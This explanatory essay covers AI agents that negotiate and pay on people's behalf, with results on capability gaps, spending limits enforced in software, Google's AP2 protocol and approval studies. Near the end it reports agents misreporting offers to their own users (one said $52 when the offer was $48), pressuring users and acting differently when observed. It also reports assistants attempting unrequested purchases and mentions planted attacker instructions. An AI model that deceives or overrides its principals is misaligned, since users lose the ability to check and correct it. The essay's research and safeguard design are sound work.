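|---|---|---|---|
| Seller downgrades to GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 926 | 680 |
| Seller downgrades to GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 931 | 777 |
| Buyer downgrades to GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 607 | 562 |
| Buyer downgrades to GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 824 | 655 |

The weaker model earned less in all four comparisons. Sellers lost more by using the weaker model when the buyer was the stronger model ($247) than when it was the weaker one ($154), as expected if losses grow with the capability gap. Buyers lost less against the stronger seller ($45) than against the weaker one ($169), perhaps because GPT-5.2 conceded little as a seller, whichever model was buying. Agreement took slightly longer when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini (2.46 rounds) than when the roles were reversed (2.03).

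None of these profits include the cost of delay. Giving a model more computation also differs from upgrading it. When Liang and Xu raised GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high in negotiations with itself, it agreed sooner, but the division of the surplus did not change significantly.

### When the provider matters more than the tier

The ranking does not hold when the two models come from different companies. Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max are flagship models like GPT-5.2, while GPT-5-mini is mid-tier. All four negotiated with GPT-5.2 in both roles under the same conditions.

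| Agent facing GPT-5.2 | Profit as buyer ($) | Profit as seller ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 918 | 467 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 845 | 843 |
| GPT-5.2 | 607 | 926 |
| GPT-5-mini | 562 | 680 |

Qwen3-Max was the best buyer of the four and the worst seller. As a seller it earned $213 less than GPT-5-mini, a lower-tier model, against the same buyer, so a firm choosing between the two by product tier would have picked the worse seller.

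Liang and Xu found differences in bargaining style that fit these results. Gemini-3-Pro's opening offers would have given it 82% to 92% of the surplus. As a seller, Qwen3-Max tended to add a margin to its cost and respond passively. The study doesn't establish what produced these habits, though the companies' training methods are an obvious possible cause.

When two flagship models from different providers swapped the roles of buyer and seller, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points, compared with about 17 points for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Choosing a different provider can therefore affect the buyer's share as much as moving up a tier.

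A test in which a model negotiates with itself can't show whether a lopsided result comes from strong buying or weak selling. When Qwen3-Max played both sides, its buyers took 91% of the surplus. Its negotiations with other models indicate that poor selling was a large part of the reason.

The same problem undermines Liang and Xu's claim that a more capable buyer doesn't necessarily earn more for its principal. With the retail price raised to $120, GPT-4o-mini buyers earned an average of $2,782 per negotiation, including failed and loss-making deals, while GPT-5.2 buyers earned $2,059. But each model bought from a copy of itself, so GPT-4o-mini also faced a much weaker seller. To support the claim, GPT-4o-mini would have to earn more than GPT-5.2 when buying from the same seller.

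### Real goods, and who would notice

In Anthropic's Project Deal, as Liang and Xu describe it, Claude agents traded employees' belongings on their behalf, with no human involved in the negotiations. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less than the weaker ones. This agrees with the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini result, which also compared models from one provider. It doesn't conflict with the Qwen3-Max result, which involved several providers.

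Project Deal is useful evidence because people's own property was at stake. But the participants were Anthropic staff, who know far more about AI agents than most people, and a one-off sale among colleagues differs from buying from a merchant that bargains all day.

A person with a weaker agent may never find out that it is losing them money, because they see the price they got but not the one a better agent would have got. The supply contracts give a rough idea of how hard it would be to tell. Among the mid-tier and flagship models, the buyer's share had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points from one negotiation to the next. To detect a difference of size *d* between two agents four times out of five, a principal would need about

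*n* = 16 × (30/*d*)<sup>2</sup>

negotiations with each agent. Against GPT-5.2 as the seller, GPT-5-mini got 2.7 points less than GPT-5.2 did as a buyer, so *n* is about 2,000. For sellers facing a GPT-5.2 buyer, the difference was 14.4 points and *n* is about 70.

Few households will ever sell 70 things through such agents, let alone with two agents under similar conditions, so most consumers would have to rely on someone else's tests. A purchasing department could easily run the comparison itself. These numbers are approximate because the spread includes different models and deliberately varied costs of delay, but ordinary purchases vary a good deal too.

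### Prompts and training can outweigh size

A principal can't do much about a model's size, but it can change the prompt. The largest test of how much the prompt matters is a competition run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in which 286 people wrote prompts for AI agents that negotiated with each other 182,812 times. According to Liang and Xu, the competition found that prompt strategy was a central driver of the results and that warm language helped in open-ended conversations. They also cite a study by Imas and colleagues in which different people wrote prompts for the same model. Differences between the people carried over into the outcomes, and the agents amplified them.

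Two people with the same model can get quite different deals depending on how they prompt it. This weakens forecasts based only on the capability gap, because a well-prompted cheap agent might beat a badly prompted expensive one. Better prompting may not help the people most at risk, though, since someone who uses the default shopping app is unlikely to write a clever prompt.

In their experiments, Liang and Xu changed how quickly the prompt said profit would shrink each round, but kept the principal's true cost of delay fixed. When profit really kept 90% of its value per round, telling a GPT-5-mini buyer that it kept only 70% raised the average payoff by $234. For a GPT-4o-mini buyer, the gain was $278. By comparison, upgrading the buyer from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 against a GPT-5-mini seller was worth $169 before any cost of delay.

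These gains are probably overstated. The researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, and the counterpart also received the false figure, which a real counterpart wouldn't. Four of the nine models had their best average results with the true figure.

Training can also matter more than model size. In Bergemann and colleagues' experiments, before any negotiation training, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B got 22% and 23% of the surplus when buying from GPT-4.1. The 14B model's clearest advantage at that stage was closing 97% of the possible deals, compared with 70% for the 8B model. After the 8B model learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations, its share of the surplus rose to 41%.

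An agent that wins a larger share of each deal can still leave its principal worse off if it closes fewer deals. After imitation training, the 14B model selling to GPT-4.1 raised its share per deal from 39% to 58%, but it closed only 49% of possible deals, down from 97%. Its overall share, the product of the two, fell from 38% to 29%. The 8B buyer's overall share, however, rose from 16% to 35%.

### Breaches don't follow the gap

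The highest breach rate in the supply contracts came from GPT-4o-mini negotiating with a copy of itself, where there was no capability gap. If a wider gap caused more breaches, agents should break their limits least often when they face an equal.

In the tournament, sellers broke their limits mostly against o3, the strongest bargainer. But DeepSeek-V3, the weakest seller and so the one with the widest capability gap, hardly ever broke its limits against o3.

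The two kinds of loss are most clearly separate in the results for the untrained Qwen3-8B. As a seller, it got 33% of the surplus from GPT-4.1 and 25% from o3-mini, which bargained harder, but its breach rate in the no-deal cases was 4% against both.

As a buyer, the same small model got very poor prices but mostly stayed within its budget. It got only 11% of the surplus from o3-mini, which would mean paying about $778 for the camera. In 800 negotiations with o3-mini, half of them no-deal cases, it went over its budget five times. For a shopper with a cheap agent, getting a poor price within the budget seems much more likely than going over it, at least when the budget is a single number.

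### No scaling law yet

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how performance changes with size, including at sizes nobody has tested. For a loss *L* and a model with *N* parameters, it might have the form

*L* = *aN*<sup>−*k*</sup>

where *a* and *k* are constants fitted to the data. To support such a law, researchers would need several sizes of otherwise similar models and a successful prediction for a size they had left out.

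Zhu and colleagues come closest to measuring how losses change with the capability gap. They tested six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, against one another and against DeepSeek-R1. Larger models generally got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers. This is good evidence of gradual improvement within one family, but the researchers fitted no formula, and they measured discounts rather than money lost or limits broken.

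Liang and Xu's Qwen3 models made fewer loss-making deals as size increased, but there were only three models, and Alibaba hasn't disclosed the size of the largest. The two models of known size are too few to test a curve with two constants, because it would fit them exactly. Negotiating speed didn't improve steadily with size. Liang and Xu present the result as evidence about one family "rather than a general scaling law", which seems right.

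Prices seem to change gradually with the capability gap, at least among models from the same family. The rate of loss-making contracts looks more like a threshold effect, since it is high in two older models that don't reason at length and almost zero in the rest. Across providers, size and tier don't predict prices reliably enough to show a consistent pattern.

Liang and Xu didn't pair GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.2, which is the most obvious missing comparison. As a buyer, GPT-4o-mini often misjudged its limit even when the seller was no more capable. A stronger seller might propose contracts that exploit those mistakes, or sensible contracts that give the buyer fewer chances to make them. We can't tell which from tests of each model against itself.

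A fuller test would take five model sizes from one family and have each negotiate with every size, including its own, using the same products and prompts and plenty of no-deal cases. Losses in equal pairings would show the effect of an agent's own weakness, and comparing them with losses in unequal pairings would show what the gap adds. Repeating the test with improved prompts would show how much of the loss a principal could avoid without paying for a larger model.

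## Limits enforced outside the model

A principal who can't afford the strongest model can still prevent most breaches by enforcing limits in software outside the model. The software compares each proposed deal with the mandate. If the budget is $800, it blocks the purchase of an $870 camera, even if the agent loses track of the budget or a seller persuades the agent to pay more.

The spending check has to run before the agent's acceptance reaches the seller. A capped payment card acts too late if the agent has already written "we have a deal at $870", because the principal may owe the money anyway. Checking early also keeps the limit private, because a seller who sees payments of $870 and $820 fail and one of $800 go through learns the buyer's approximate maximum.

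### Checking a camera purchase

Suppose a photography studio lets its agent buy cameras under three rules:

- at most $800 per camera, including tax and delivery
- at most $2,000 a month in total
- only two listed models, from three approved sellers, with no service contract

The studio has spent $1,000 this month and has scheduled another payment of $250. The agent negotiates a price of $715, plus 8% sales tax and $25 for delivery. The check would then run as follows:

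1. The software reads the deal from a form with separate fields for the seller, product, quantity, price, tax, delivery and extras.
2. It calculates the full bill, $715 × 1.08 + $25 = $797.20, which is within the $800 limit.
3. It adds the bill to the month's other spending. The total is $1,000 + $250 + $797.20 = $2,047.20, so it refuses the deal and gives the agent the reason.
4. The agent gets the price down to $670. The bill is now $748.60 and the month's total $1,998.60, and both are within their limits.
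5. The software compares the seller, product and extras with the permitted list. The seller has added a service contract, so the software refuses again.
6. The agent has the seller remove the contract. The software sends the acceptance and immediately adds $748.60 to the month's spending.

The third step depends on counting the scheduled $250. Otherwise, the first deal would have passed at $1,797.20, and the studio would have gone over budget when the scheduled payment went out. For this reason, Dakota, a payments company, counts scheduled payments in the period when they fall due. The last step matters if several agents share a budget, since two agents that each read a balance of $750 could both spend it.

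### What the software needs to know

Software that enforces a spending limit can only check the figures it is given. If the agent leaves out the delivery charge, the software will approve the wrong total, just as a model would. It is safer to take the bill from the seller's checkout system than from the agent. The software should also recalculate totals. In the few supply contracts where a unit price appeared in the field for the total payment, a simple cap would have allowed almost any purchase.

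Contracts over quantity need a profit calculation, because no single price per unit is safe. For a buyer with low demand in Liang and Xu's supply contracts, the formula for expected sales gives these break-even prices:

| Units ordered | Expected revenue ($) | Highest price per unit without a loss ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,750 | 58.33 |
| 40 | 2,161 | 54.02 |
| 50 | 2,350 | 47.00 |

A cap of $54 a unit is about right for 40 units, but it would also allow a purchase of 50 units for $2,700, on which the buyer would lose $350 on average. Software that calculates the profit on each proposed contract would reject that deal, as well as the purchase of 40 units for $2,400 that one agent wrongly treated as profitable.

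The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. If someone enters an average demand of 80 when it is really 40, the software will approve contracts that lose money.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A studio can run such a check on its own computers, but a merchant or bank cannot tell what the studio authorized. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give them a common way to find out, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

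In AP2, a "Mandate" is a digitally signed record of an authorization. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each starts as an "open" Mandate, which lists conditions, and leads to a "closed" one for a specific purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent buys something while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts the conditions, and a screen controlled by ordinary software shows them to the user.
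2. The user approves them, and the software signs the open Mandates. They include the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a description of its contents.
4. The agent signs closed Mandates for that cart.
5. The user's payment provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's conditions before it releases a payment credential. The merchant does the same for the items.
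6. The merchant and the payment processor issue signed receipts that record whether they accepted or rejected the purchase.

Even if the merchant uses a language model for other work, these checks must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input.

Under the rules in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a payment must fall within a stated range and go to a listed payee. For repeated purchases, the new amount plus all earlier ones must not exceed the total budget. In the worked example, an agent pays $199 under a $200 cap, and the authorization expires after an hour.

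Every item in the cart must also match one the user listed, in the right quantity, so an unlisted $400 lens offered for $100 would fail even if the total were within budget.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from planting instructions that a shopping agent will follow. It therefore treats every language model as a potential attacker and relies on checks outside the model to limit the damage. An agent may still choose a bad product, but it can't spend more than the limit the user signed.

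This holds only if the companies involved run the checks and agree on what the numbers mean. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, yet the example beside the definition is 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company writes 20000 to mean $200 and another reads it as dollars, the cap becomes $20,000, and the check will consistently approve purchases that exceed the intended limit. Developers can easily fix this.

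### Does a signed record settle who pays?

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by Aashis Luitel, describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the shopper's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

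In Luitel's example, the agent could buy the shirt because the shopper had given it general access to the account weeks earlier. AP2 guards against this by requiring the merchant to receive a Checkout Mandate before completing the sale. If the shopper never signed one, the merchant should refuse the order. This protection is weaker when the agent's provider signs on the shopper's behalf, which AP2 also allows, because the merchant then has to trust that the provider obtained the shopper's approval.

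Even a perfect record doesn't determine who bears a loss. Suppose a shopper signs an authorization to buy a camera for up to $800, and the agent buys a listed model for $790 from a shop with a terrible reputation. The record proves that the purchase met the conditions, which helps the shop and not the shopper. If the price was $870 and the payment provider skipped the check, the record shows that the provider made the mistake, but somebody still has to write a rule that makes the provider pay.

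AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks set their own liability rules, and its specification doesn't cover dispute handling. For now, shoppers who use it get better evidence but no guarantee of a refund. This division of labor is still fair, because a network can't sensibly assign blame without knowing what the user authorized.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would require some agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Luitel objects that the bill doesn't expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the final charge across all the companies involved.

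### Approval layers in procurement

Firms that negotiate with suppliers have an easier problem, because they control their own purchasing systems. Walmart's agents come from a company called Pactum, and Liang and Xu write that Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers. They list four kinds of safeguard around such systems:

- approval rules, such as a maximum order value
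- databases for checking costs
- procedures for passing unusual cases to someone with more authority
- human sign-off

A contract for 50 units at $54 might pass the first layer, fail the second because the expected revenue is too low, and go to a purchasing manager under the third. Liang and Xu's experiments included none of the four layers, so their results show why firms would want them but not how many bad contracts each one stops. Figures from firms would be more useful.

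Liang and Xu recommend automated profit checks for weaker models and lighter monitoring for stronger ones. Lighter human monitoring makes sense for stronger models, but there is little reason to drop the automated check. The check takes almost no computing time and would have stopped the three loss-making contracts that flagship models signed with other providers' models.

### What a cap lets through

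A price cap does not prevent overpayment below the cap. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), a study of how many sellers a purchasing agent should approach at once, acknowledges that its single cap treats all prices below it as equivalent and leaves out delivery, warranty and other terms. With a $1,200 cap, the software approves a camera at $1,100 as readily as at $900, and settling early makes the higher price more likely.

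*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) found that models treat a stated price cap much like an enforced one. The study gave 16 models a suitable product, a price ceiling and an instruction to complete the purchase. The models bought in 91% to 99% of cases when the price was between 12% and 90% of the ceiling, and in 0.4% of cases when it was 120%. An enforced cap would therefore have added little protection in that test, where prices were fixed and the agent didn't have to bargain. The models held back at high prices below the ceiling only when the instruction told them to check with the user if unsure.

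To limit overpayment, the studio's software could also refuse anything above the going rate, or ask the principal first. AP2 defines no such condition, but it lets developers add new ones if they specify exactly how to test them.

Some terms are hard to test. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Software can easily enforce the price limit, but somebody has to turn "close" into a list of acceptable seats, and the list may leave out a good one. AP2 lets a merchant bring the user back to confirm when a request is too vague. A second language model could also judge whether the seats are close enough, but its judgment can be wrong too.

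### A $20,000 limit that should have been $10,000

The cap itself may be wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical company that authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through a negotiation that takes several days, the principal realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it in the company's access-control system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, and it closes a deal above the new limit.

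If the deal was for $14,000, it was within the original limit but over the current one, so the software has to look up the limit when the agent accepts rather than when the negotiation begins. No check could have helped before the principal noticed the mistake, because $14,000 was within the limit the company had set.

AP2's signed records make a limit harder to change, since a record signed on Monday still shows Monday's limit on Thursday. AP2 recommends that authorizations expire as soon as the task allows. A one-hour authorization would have expired long before the server deal closed, but the principal would have had to renew it repeatedly during the negotiation.

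When a limit changes, earlier spending should still count. Dakota carries past payments over to the amended budget. If a company has spent $7,000 of a $20,000 budget and cuts the budget to $10,000, the agent has $3,000 left.

A deal can also change after approval. In an example from *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026), a buyer with a budget of 1,000 arranges delivery of 90 units, and a road closure then threatens to delay it. The carrier may offer faster transport for an extra fee. If the original deal cost 960 and the fee is 60, the total of 1,020 is over budget, so the software has to check the revised deal as if it were new.

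Reid and colleagues suggest two further protections for cases like the server purchase. The agent could ask for confirmation before committing, or the marketplace could impose a cooling-off period during which the principal can cancel. A cooling-off period protects a principal who isn't available to answer questions, but the seller has to hold the stock without knowing whether the sale will go through.

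### When should an agent ask first?

Asking the principal to approve every deal would catch some of the mistakes that fixed rules miss, but it would give up much of the convenience of an agent. Shimizu and colleagues studied which purchases people would let an agent make without asking. Fifteen people judged 270 imagined purchases of clothing and hotel rooms, choosing for each whether the agent should refrain from buying, ask first or buy automatically. One person judged all 270 and the others judged 60 each, giving 1,110 answers.

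In the starting version of each case, the product suited the shopper, the information about it was good, the price was normal, and the shopper could return it. The researchers then changed one or two of these details at a time.

Even when everything favored the purchase, only 26 of 63 answers allowed the agent to buy automatically. Another 33 required it to ask first, and 4 told it not to buy. People allowed automatic purchases in 50% of hotel cases but only 25% of clothing cases, and nearly everyone wanted to confirm a final sale. Otherwise they disagreed a lot, especially about price, so no single rule would have suited them all.

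The researchers recruited participants from their own network, and the participants were imagining themselves as someone else. Two of them had co-written the study, although removing their answers didn't change the main results. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to what shoppers want, but the finding that people differ is probably sound.

Without any personal rules, the models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where the person had not allowed it. The rates fell to between 11% and 48% when the prompt included a short list summarizing each person's preferences. Imperfect lists may explain some of the remaining purchases, but a principal who wants certainty would need software outside the model to enforce the rules.

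The list also made agents more cautious about automatic purchases that were wanted, and the share they failed to make rose from 15% to 36%.

Asking selectively worked better. The researchers had a separate, cheaper model check whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern, such as whether a shoe was wide enough. If it didn't, the agent had to ask the shopper to confirm the purchase. Under the most permissive instruction, this stopped every automatic purchase based on weak information and required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agent had asked about every purchase. The researchers wrote the product information to be clearly adequate or inadequate, so real product pages would be a harder test.

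### People approve things they didn't ask for

A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the principal notices the mistake. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which nobody had requested. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

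| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked (%) | 59.6 | 53.9 | 39.6 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Approved $12 travel insurance when asked (%) | 35 | 50 | 61 |
| Approved $25 lounge pass when asked (%) | 32 | 39 | 61 |

The reviewing model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Standing rules did worst, mostly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved the actions when asked. Only the "never" rules worked like an enforced limit, and participants rarely chose them.

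Not all of these approvals were careless. Someone who is offered a $25 lounge pass may decide that they want it, and their approval then authorizes the purchase. There was also no real money at stake. But people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, and it is hard to believe that a third of them would have bought the pass on their own.

The principal also depends on what the agent reports. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some of them, a simulated user advised the agent and had to consent to the final deal. Agents with an active user got 13.7% more for that user on average. An initial consultation alone produced about half of that gain, and a user who only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you" produced none.

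In 14.3% of games, agents misled or pressured their own user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. The simulated users couldn't see the messages between the two agents, so they couldn't check what their agent told them. An approval screen should therefore show the terms taken directly from the seller's offer, as AP2's does, rather than the agent's summary.

### The cost of a question

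Asking is worthwhile when

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the purchase is a mistake, *L* is the loss if it is, *d* is the chance that the principal notices, and *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose one purchase in ten is a mistake and the principal catches 60% of them, roughly the share of unrequested actions that people blocked in Yan's study when every action needed their approval. For a $30 shirt that costs $8 to return, asking the principal first saves an average of 0.6 × 0.1 × $8, or $0.48. For a $700 camera that the shopper can't return or resell, it saves $42. If answering takes $1 worth of the principal's time, the agent should buy the shirt without asking and ask about the camera.

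Delay can matter more than the time spent answering. If there is a 10% chance that someone else buys the camera before the principal answers, and the deal is worth $80 to the principal, waiting adds an expected cost of $8. Asking about the camera is still worthwhile at a total cost of $9.

But *d* may fall as the number of questions rises. If the principal gets so used to approving shirts that they would catch only one mistake in ten, asking about the camera saves $7 and costs $9. A shopping app could avoid this by approving small, returnable purchases automatically, asking about expensive or nonreturnable ones, and refusing anything above the price limit without asking.
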